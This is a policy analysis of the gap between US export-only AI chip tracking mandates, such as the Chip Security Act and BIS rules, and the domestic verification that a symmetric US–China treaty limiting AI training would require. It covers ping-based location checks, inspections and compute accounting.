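# The reciprocity gap between export-only AI chip mandates and symmetric treaty obligations

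## AI chips, export controls and treaty verification

An AI chip is a processor that performs the large parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most capable ones, mainly to keep them out of China, and bills in Congress would require checks on where exported chips end up. Some researchers also want to use chips to verify a treaty limiting AI development, because counting and inspecting them looks like one of the more practical ways to check that each party complies. Export controls and treaty verification share much of their technology, but export controls bind those who send American chips abroad or hold them there, while a treaty would also bind the United States in its own data centers.

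### Why chips are a point of control

"Compute" means the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers), in operations per second, or in chips of a reference type such as the Nvidia H100. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of these chips working together in a data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

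Ansari gives three reasons why regulators turn to compute before data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. A government can deny chips to a buyer. Operations can also be counted, which gives a rough proxy for what a model can do. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

Only a handful of companies design and make the leading AI chips, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A rule that binds those companies therefore covers nearly every advanced chip when it is sold.

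Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, some to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some to distributors, which pass them to many small resellers around the world. Smugglers work at the reseller end of this chain. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald described the usual method, in which a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Nobody knows precisely how many chips are smuggled. One estimate in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) put the number at 100,000 controlled chips in 2024, with a plausible range from tens of thousands to a million.

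### How an export control works

An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people, or for certain uses, without government permission. This permission is called a license, and it can carry conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on "dual-use" goods, such as AI chips, which have both civilian and military uses.

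US export controls reach unusually far. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and certain foreign-made products of American technology. The last category matters for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading designs. The regulations distinguish between exports, which leave the United States, re-exports, which go from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change the user or use within a single foreign country. If one company in Kuala Lumpur sells a server to another in the same city, US law therefore applies to the sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes US government guidance that "the law follows the goods" to explain why foreign resellers are liable too.

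Whether a covered item requires a license depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use, and BIS often changes the requirements. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened controls elsewhere by requiring a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers more likely than most countries to be diversion points. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter, re-exporter or transferor meets reporting duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

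Some permissions carry continuing obligations. For example, foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS can also send officials abroad before it grants a license or after the goods arrive. These officials must take due care within the host country's jurisdiction and, as far as possible, act consistently with its laws. BIS can fine foreign violators on its own authority, but criminal cases require an indictment and usually extradition.

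Enforcement is the weak point. Avellar and Grunewald describe a bureau with a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027. They also describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected to Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped servers to China and staged non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

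### How treaty verification differs

In treaty verification, each state party gives the others evidence about its own conduct, often through an international body. The evidence might be a declaration, a camera feed or access for inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency fills this role for nuclear material, and its tools include cameras in tamper-indicating housings.

Under American export controls, the foreign owner of a chip, or the company that sold it, supplies information to BIS, but the regulations give foreign governments no matching right to learn what happens in American data centers. Under a treaty with equal duties, the United States would both inspect other parties and be inspected by them.

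Export agencies also mostly worry about smugglers and front companies, which want to avoid discovery, while a treaty has to hold up against a government with an intelligence service and perhaps little fear of getting caught. IAPS puts treaty verification, together with the hardest export cases, in a class that demands "provably secure" software or hardware. A system can satisfy the Commerce Department if the department trusts the people running it, but China would have little reason to accept readings from servers that only Americans control.

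Even so, the tools for export enforcement and treaty verification overlap a good deal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists location tracking by signal timing among its treaty tools but rates its precision as relatively low. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement is a chance to test methods that a later agreement could use. The institutional overlap already exists, since BIS (2026) describes its mission as ensuring "an effective export control and treaty compliance system".

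### Where a chip is, who uses it and what it computes

Checks on a chip can establish where it is, who is using it or what it is being used for. Avellar and Grunewald call these end-location, end-user and end-use verification. Establishing one often leaves the others unknown.

To verify a chip's location, an inspector can visit the site and read serial numbers, or watch over a live video link. BIS could also demand that an owner deliver a randomly chosen chip to a US embassy within a day or two, which would be hard if the chip were in another country. To identify the user, exporters examine company records for hidden owners. Near-term methods for checking how chips are used are modest. An exporter compares the customer's declared purpose with its known line of business, or an auditor reviews how much capacity a cloud company has supplied to each client.

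Remote access allows a chip to stay where its license permits while a customer in another country rents it over the internet. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the legal treatment of such rentals to a 2009 BIS opinion that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. Until November 2026, US export controls therefore did not bar a data center in Malaysia from renting controlled chips to a company in China.

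The November rule narrows that opening. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that supplies a large volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users, and applying that exemption honestly requires someone to know what the chips are computing.

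The third question is the hardest, and a treaty limiting AI training could hardly avoid it. Researchers have trained classifiers that detect AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari notes that this result comes from cooperative settings, and that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but these are meant for debugging and offer little protection against tampering. A secure on-chip meter would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Location checks are much closer to use, which helps explain why the American debate has settled on them.

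### Ping-based location verification

A "ping" is a short message that one computer sends to another to time the reply. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its response with a secret key unique to it, so another machine cannot answer in its place. The server records how long the whole exchange takes.

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. Since the measured time covers the journey out and back, the one-way time is at most half of it:

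maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore means the chip is within 100 km of the server. However, an adversary might use radio or satellite links, which can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, so a cautious inspector would accept a looser distance limit.

| Round-trip time | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum light speed |
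|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

These are upper limits, and the chip may be much closer, because internet traffic seldom takes the direct route and congestion adds more delay. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. A slow reply may therefore mean only that the connection is bad, though a fast one is strong evidence that the chip is near. If the limit is calculated cautiously, using the speed of light in a vacuum, the test would often fail to confirm that a nearby chip is nearby, perhaps more than half the time in the IAPS trials.

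A rough location is often enough to detect smuggling. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out southern China, roughly 2,000 km away, on either assumption about signal speed. Singapore is only about 300 km away, so ruling it out takes a reply in less than 3 milliseconds, even at fiber speed. Using several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the limits set by all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that go beyond these hard limits by using past delay data to find the most probable location.

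The cost is small by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have tested a rudimentary version on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed it is building its own.

An operator can still cheat by slowing the replies, which blurs a chip's position. Private fiber lines can make a chip look closer than it is if the location model assumes ordinary internet delays, and an intruder who controls the landmark can falsify the timing. The method also works only on chips that are running and connected, so it can't locate chips in shipping crates or warehouses.

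Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that a ping would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip". That appeals to buyers worried about trade secrets, but it seriously limits what a treaty inspector can learn from even a perfect ping, because a chip training a forbidden model and a chip forecasting the weather can return the same reply in the same time.

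### Two identical chips

If an American company installs an AI chip in Virginia and a Malaysian company installs an identical one near Kuala Lumpur, both chips provide the same compute, and either could contribute to training a frontier model.

The Malaysian company's supplier now needs a license to send it the chip. If the company later sells the chip to another Malaysian company, American law applies to the sale. The data center also needs a license if it starts supplying large volumes of compute to Chinese companies. BIS officials may ask to see the chip, and the bills in Congress would add a check for illegal diversion, perhaps by pinging the chip. The exemption for US-headquartered companies would make it easier for an American company to operate the same chip in Malaysia, but the exporter would still have to report.

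The export regulations nominally cover the chip in Virginia too, since they cover everything in the United States, but BIS does not count a shipment within the country as an export. The owner can move the chip to Texas, sell it to another American company or switch it from weather forecasting to a frontier training run without an export license. The owner also does not have to let any foreign government ping the chip.

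If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, a chip in Virginia and one in Malaysia would be equivalent for that purpose. Chinese inspectors would want at least as much evidence about the chip in Virginia as American officials now seek about the one in Malaysia. The reciprocity gap is the difference between what a controlling state, here the United States, requires of chips abroad and what it accepts for its own.

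## What the US export mandates bind and what they leave out

The Chip Security Act, the main bill in Congress for tracking AI chips, would have the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported chips have not ended up in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bill dates from May 2025, and its drafters have rewritten it several times. As of early December 2026 it is not law, but congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

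In June, Representative Huizenga of Michigan proposed adding a long and detailed chip security section to the House's defense bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The section covers AI chips sent to any foreign country, friendly or not, but leaves out chips in the United States.

### From the 2025 bill to the 2026 amendment

The July 15 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give Commerce a year to start requiring location verification on AI chips before export, up from 180 days in the original bill. It also lists some ways to comply without tracking software, such as site audits.

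The earlier text also required Commerce to study stronger mechanisms for later use. The topics included workload verification (checking what a chip is computing) and ways to alter how illicitly acquired chips function. By August 2025, both topics had been removed. Losing workload verification matters for a treaty on AI training, which depends on knowing what chips are doing. Commerce could still study it under a catch-all for other methods of preventing unauthorized use, but would not be required to.

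The August text, Huizenga's (2025) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, was a discussion draft for the previous year's defense bill. It let Commerce keep a record of chips, but the drafters had left a bracketed note beside that power: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The draft also required "any covered integrated circuit product" to incorporate later enhancements, without mentioning export. Since these enhancements were to mechanisms that only exported chips needed, a court would probably have read the requirement as limited to exports, but the wording didn't settle it. Both 2025 drafts contain four "rules of construction", which exclude certain readings of the law, but none of them concerns chips in the United States.

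In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a new version of the Chip Security Act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main clause, which now requires a mechanism that shows whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", rather than location verification as such. A company could in principle comply without revealing exactly where its chip is, as long as it can rule out the forbidden countries.

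The committee wanted this verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text weakens that to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself sends to Congress. The last of the text's six rules of construction is about chips in the United States.

### Where the bill stands

The House passed its defense bill, H.R. 8800, on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but neither that vote nor Huizenga's submission shows that the House adopted his amendment.

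In the Senate, the route for the chip bills was a manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of a bill. A July 15 news report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), said the package was expected to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. It also said the House committee had advanced versions of all three with significant bipartisan support. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected within days. The two chambers were still at different stages in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared a bill from the full House with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

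Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and cited a Bloomberg report that the defense bill's text could come out within days.

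As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text, so it is unknown whether it keeps the sixth rule of construction. The export-only scope seems more likely to survive. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act in the package as covering chips shipped abroad, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, summed it up by saying "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". If the final text covers only exported chips, it will leave out domestic chips even without an explicit exclusion.

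The two companion bills also concern what foreigners can obtain. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and would give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. Faisal describes nothing in either bill that limits what an American company may do with the same hardware at home.

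### Which chips, and when

Under Huizenga's June text, the mandate covers a chip when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Britain and Japan count as foreign countries, as does Malaysia. The text takes its definitions of these terms from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind US controls on dual-use goods.

The text identifies the chips by their Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes that Commerce assigns to controlled goods. It lists 3A090 for chips, 4A090 for computers containing them, and some related codes, and adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" to make it harder to avoid the rules by redesigning a product. Commerce would have to keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only products designed or marketed for data centers. The definition excludes ordinary central processors and network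 switches that mainly route traffic.

It is less clear whether the mandate covers chips already in foreign data centers when the rule takes effect. The 2025 drafts required a mechanism "before" export, so they clearly covered only future exports. The June text drops that word and applies to any covered product "that is exported". Commerce might try to read this as including chips already abroad, but the more natural reading is that they stay outside the mandate until someone moves or resells them.

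Commerce would have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations and a year to finish them. If the defense bill becomes law this month, the first checks would become mandatory around December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until late 2030, because the first assessment of possible enhancements is due within two years and Commerce would then have up to two more years to require them. The June 2026 text says that Commerce "may" require enhancements it finds appropriate, whereas the July 2025 draft said "shall".

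Rehman, who claims no legal experience, argues that these deadlines are far too long and assumes that industry pressure extended them. The deadlines are maximums, so the Commerce Department could move faster if it wanted to.

### Four kinds of check

The June text defines a chip security mechanism broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and gives four kinds of example:

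- periodic audits or inventories at the site that Commerce approved for the chip
- periodic attestations, in which a company states that all its chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification using a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not illegally reached a destination of concern

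Commerce decides which of these to require. It could therefore satisfy the statute without pinging a single chip.

The attestation option mainly suits American cloud companies. A US-headquartered company or its subsidiary can use it if Commerce determines that the company keeps continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. The June text also lets Commerce accept attestations from another entity it considers reliable, which might benefit a trusted foreign operator. The 2025 drafts had no such provision.

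These options would produce very different evidence. A ping gives Commerce a measurement that doesn't depend entirely on the owner's word, while an attestation relies on that word, backed by penalties for lying. An audit can be strong evidence, but only if the operator can't prepare for it. Rehman points out that the bill provides for "periodic" audits but doesn't specify random or short-notice ones, so an operator might be able to move what it wants to hide before the auditors arrive. That seems a correct reading of the text, although Commerce could still include surprise visits in its regulations.

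None of the four examples necessarily shows what a chip is computing. The text's opening assessment is meant to find ways to tell whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed", but its binding requirement mentions only diversion. A data center could pass every check while renting the chip to a forbidden customer over the internet. BIS's November rule covers some of those rentals.

### Records, variation and waivers

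The June text would allow Commerce to verify who owns exported chips and where they are, and to keep a record of each covered chip's location and user. To compile that record, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting a chip bound for a foreign country.

The power to keep the record is oddly broad. The clauses on verifying ownership and location and on demanding information apply only to chips sent or transferred abroad, but the record-keeping clause between them refers to covered chips without that limit. Read alone, it would let Commerce list chips in Virginia as well. Commerce would still have no power under the section to make a Virginia owner report anything, so any domestic list would depend on voluntary reports and other sources. This is the nearest the June text comes to a national register, and it looks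 more like loose drafting than a plan.

Commerce may also require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties. It must consider the risk of diversion, national security and foreign policy. It might accept attestations from an American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur but demand pings and audits from a local company in the same city. Britain might get lighter treatment than Malaysia. This lets the agency focus on the places where smuggling is most likely, but it means that the mandate treats even foreign owners differently from one another.

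The draft regulations must explain how the checks can work in countries whose laws protect personal data or require companies to store data locally, but foreign governments get no say in the outcome and no access to the record. Foreign buyers might benefit, because Commerce may recommend looser export controls for chips that carry a security mechanism.

Commerce may waive any of the section's requirements. It must first consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. It must also find that its existing export powers have failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. The concern is that buyers might switch to untracked foreign chips. Commerce must give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The July 2025 draft required seven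 days' notice, but Commerce first had to try a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods.

### "Does not direct" is weaker than "forbids"

Under all six rules of construction in the June text, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary to" do certain things. This shared wording prevents a court or a member of Congress from claiming that the law requires Commerce to do those things, but it does not by itself prohibit Commerce from doing them.

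The first rule concerns mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function. Its examples are a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The second concerns location verification that requires physical changes to hardware. The 2025 drafts referred to "hardware-based" location verification, and the newer wording makes it clearer that Commerce could require software that uses a chip's existing security features.

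Because Commerce has power over exported chips, "does not direct" leaves it some discretion over them. Its basic mandate is to verify whether a chip has been diverted, which a kill switch does not do, so Commerce would struggle to justify one on that basis. The later enhancements offer a better argument, since Commerce must study ways to prevent unauthorized use and may then require additional mechanisms. A future Secretary could cite that provision to argue for geofencing on chips bound for a risky country.

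The sixth rule covers chips in the United States. "Does not direct" has a different effect here because the section never gives Commerce the power to require a mechanism on a chip that stays in the country, so there is little discretion for the phrase to preserve. Commerce would need authority from another law. The sixth rule does not forbid that, and the fifth leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. The section imposes no domestic duty, but Congress remains free to pass a domestic mandate later.

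The remaining two rules protect companies that fabricate chips without designing them, and exporters of products that are not meant for AI data centers.

### The Malaysian chip and its twin in Virginia

Suppose the June text becomes law and the regulations are in force. A cloud company in Malaysia and another in Virginia each order an AI chip from the same production run.

| Step | Chip in Malaysia | Chip in Virginia |
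|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Needs a security mechanism, which Commerce chooses | No mechanism |
| Verification | Commerce may verify owner and location | No power to verify under the section |
| Record | Commerce may record location and end user, and demand the information | Commerce could arguably record it, but can't demand the information |
| Failed check or tampering | Regulations may require a report to BIS | No report |
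| Sale to another local company | Counts as a transfer, so the mandate applies again | No duty |
| Later enhancements | Commerce may require them at export or transfer | No enhancements |

The Malaysian chip also needs an export license under the November rule, unless the exemption for US-headquartered companies applies. The Chip Security text has no such exemption, so an American company that operates the chip in Malaysia would still need a mechanism, though an attestation might be enough.

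If the chip in Malaysia stops responding to pings, its owner would have a reasonable time to investigate and fix the problem. After that, the final regulations may require a report to BIS. A false report or a missing mechanism would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act and carry that act's penalties.

The Virginia company has no duty under the section, whatever it does with its chip inside the United States. It could even rent remote use of the chip to a customer in Malaysia, because the section applies only when the hardware moves. Other export rules might still apply to the customer.

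Each chip's treatment can also change when it crosses a border. If the Virginia company sells its chip to a buyer in Johor three years later, the sale is an export and the mandate applies from then on. If the Malaysian company ships its chip back to Virginia, the sixth rule applies, and nothing directs Commerce to keep checking the chip.

Nvidia's own policy makes a similar distinction. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company announced on November 30 that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) from outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal adds that the software can track processors for US government audits. The Malaysian company may therefore have to run tracking software even if the Chip Security Act fails, while the announcement does not require this of the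 company in Virginia.

### Why the bill stops at the border

The drafters had smuggling in mind, and the evidence for it is now hard to dispute. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

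The usual smuggling route starts with a legal import into a third country, and that import is a natural point to attach a mechanism. Commerce would learn little about that route from checking a chip that stays in Virginia, because that chip hasn't been diverted.

The June text also takes its legal basis from export law. It adds to Commerce's powers under that law, treats violations as export violations and leaves much of the work to a bureau that already licenses exports. Congress could write a domestic mandate governing how American companies hold equipment in their own buildings, but it would have to decide which agency runs it, what powers that agency has and what the penalties are.

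The mandate is also part of a trade with foreign buyers. Huizenga's August 2025 draft opens with findings that security mechanisms might allow looser export controls and larger shipments to foreign partners. A Malaysian buyer could accept a location ping in return for easier access to chips. An American buyer already has that access, so the government has no similar benefit to offer.

These reasons justify an export-only scope for an export law. They don't bear on whether chips in Virginia are training a model that a treaty would prohibit, a question the bill does not claim to answer. The scope has a weakness even against smuggling, because someone who buys servers inside the United States and ships them out under a false label will not install a security mechanism first. The shipment is illegal, but no ping will reveal it unless the chip already had the software for some other reason. Checks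 on every chip from its first sale would catch more of these cases, but they would also regulate many American owners who never export anything.

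## What a symmetric treaty would require inside the United States

A treaty limiting AI training would have to cover chips used inside the United States, which the Chip Security Act does not. The most detailed plans for verifying compliance with such a treaty come from researchers rather than governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) goes furthest, with fifteen articles of draft treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely.

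*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI, without specifying what those rules would be. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, covers several kinds of agreement, from sharing chips to regulating what data centers compute.

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and the other three with a training limit set it 10 to 1,000 times higher. A looser limit would let American companies train larger models, but inspectors would still have to locate the chips and find out what they are being used for.

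### Declarations, sites, inspectors and factories

| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a party declares | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and training runs above 10²² FLOP | Uses of thousands of chips over several months | Computations in large and small data centers |
| Where the chips sit | Monitored facilities, with small clusters moved into larger ones | No required move | No required move |
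| Who or what checks | Inspectors, cameras, sensors, chip features, intelligence agencies | Chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies | Verification hardware and inspectors, plus a data center that all sides have verified |
| Chip factories | Monitoring from fabrication onward | Production tracking | Production tracking and factory inspections |

The draft treaty's threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. That is 253,440 units of total processing performance, about 1/47 of the threshold in BIS's November rule. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training begins, and about two years to reach the level at which training is banned. Scher and colleagues expect even this threshold to be hard to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find.

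Each party would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find its clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register to the coalition's technical body. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Each party would have to update its register at least every 90 days, and the technical body would have to pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a somewhat similar record of exported chips, but no foreign government could read it.

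Baker and colleagues would exempt small operators. They would have each state declare the models, data and code behind its large-scale computing, preferably through technology that keeps the contents secret. The state would then have to show that its known data centers have no undeclared uses and that it has no hidden data centers. Harack and colleagues include small data centers because they assume that companies will learn to train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, a government could evade a rule that covers only large sites by splitting the work among small ones.

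Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the others:

- security features built into the chips, which log what they do
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange
- analog sensors, such as power meters, which show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
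- national intelligence

The three technical layers still have unsolved problems, and a determined state could probably get around them today. The other three could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how well those people keep quiet. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that states couldn't yet verify rules on data center computations but might be able to after a few years of serious effort.

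Scher and colleagues propose using on-site inspectors now rather than waiting for better technology. For any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors representing the United States and China must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. Their commentary contradicts the treaty text by saying that runs in this range need a report but not approval.

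The draft also allows challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that a party suspects of breaking the rules. The host country must grant access within 24 hours but need not accept more than 20 inspections a year. Each inspection requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The veto would matter most for hidden sites, which challenge inspections are meant for, because declared sites would still be monitored continuously.

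Inspectors would monitor AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reach a declared facility. They would also monitor the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If inspectors can't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. The executive council could also cap annual production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. Most of this monitoring would happen in Asia, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, but a factory in the United States would face the same rules.

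### A large data center in Virginia

Suppose a cloud company in Virginia runs a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the speeds the draft treaty assumes, the site could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. It would be one of the easiest sites for inspectors to find and one of the first they visit.

The company would keep the building and own the chips. It would have to accept tamper-resistant cameras and measurements of its power use and network traffic, and would preferably house its AI chips apart from unrelated computers. A small firm with 100 H100s in an office would probably have to move them into a larger facility and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues note that cloud customers already work this way, but that might not reassure a firm that bought its own chips to keep its data in its own building.

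Congress would have to make these duties binding on private companies, as it did in 1998 for the treaty banning chemical weapons. If the government took chips for public use, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay for them. As a precedent for the continuous presence of inspectors, Scher and colleagues cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two at each commercial nuclear plant. This shows that American industry can tolerate resident inspectors, but it is weaker evidence for foreign ones, because the commission's inspectors work for the American government.

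The larger change would be to the company's business. It could no longer rent out the site for frontier training. It also couldn't heavily retrain existing models, because the draft bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. It could still run existing models for customers (inference), and the technical body could grant exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

Inspectors would then have to tell inference from training. One way is to restrict the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, whereas a chatbot's answers are short strings of text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could run a chatbot but could contribute little to a large training run. This approach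 would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would never have to see the company's code.

Another method, compute accounting, audits chip time. The company declares what its chips did, inspectors rerun a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust, and the two sides add up the hours. The company passes if the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run.

The strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP makes inspection demanding. At the draft's assumed speeds, a run of that size takes about 280,000 chip-hours, while the Virginia site has 72 million available in a 30-day month. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the site's computing that month. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a run of that size would take the whole site nearly four months, and inspectors could rely on much rougher accounts.

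If no method gives inspectors enough assurance, the draft requires the company to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stay off. This gives the company a reason to cooperate, but it also makes the company's revenue depend on how good the inspectors' tools are.

To move a chip from Virginia to Texas, a company would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. To withdraw from the treaty, the United States would have to give 12 months' notice, and during that time it would have to disable every cluster above the 16-chip threshold or put it under the coalition's control.

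Baker and colleagues' approach would be less disruptive. Technicians would attach taps and sensors that both sides have examined, and small trusted clusters would analyze the readings without revealing the company's models to either government. Secrecy is a harder problem at military and intelligence data centers, where the draft treaty allows more automated checks and less physical access.

### The coverage argument

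Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. Enforcement therefore has three tasks: preventing monitored sites from breaking the rules, ensuring that new chips go to monitored sites, and having inspectors find existing chips that nobody has declared.

An export-only mandate fails the principle as soon as the agreement limits training. The mandate doesn't cover the data center in Virginia, which has enough capacity to exceed the draft treaty's limit several times a day, and better tracking in Malaysia can't make up for that. A treaty that restrained every country except the United States would also do little to slow the most advanced AI, because American companies are in the lead. A pause by China alone wouldn't delay the frontier at all, while Scher and colleagues estimated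 in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

However, the principle leaves open who must control the capacity. The United States could pass a law that limits training at home and send its own inspectors to data centers in Virginia. Formally, this would bring American capacity under control without admitting foreign officials. Koopmanschap and Barten's work can't settle whether that would be enough, because they assume that each government enforces the rules properly and don't cover how the United States and China would verify each other's compliance.

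The case for foreign access therefore also assumes that China would not take the American government's word. Scher and colleagues expect each government to distrust the other. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that states may refuse to limit themselves if they can't tell whether others are doing the same. This seems right for a limit that would require each side to give up a great deal, but for less demanding promises, a public American law and ordinary intelligence gathering might be enough.

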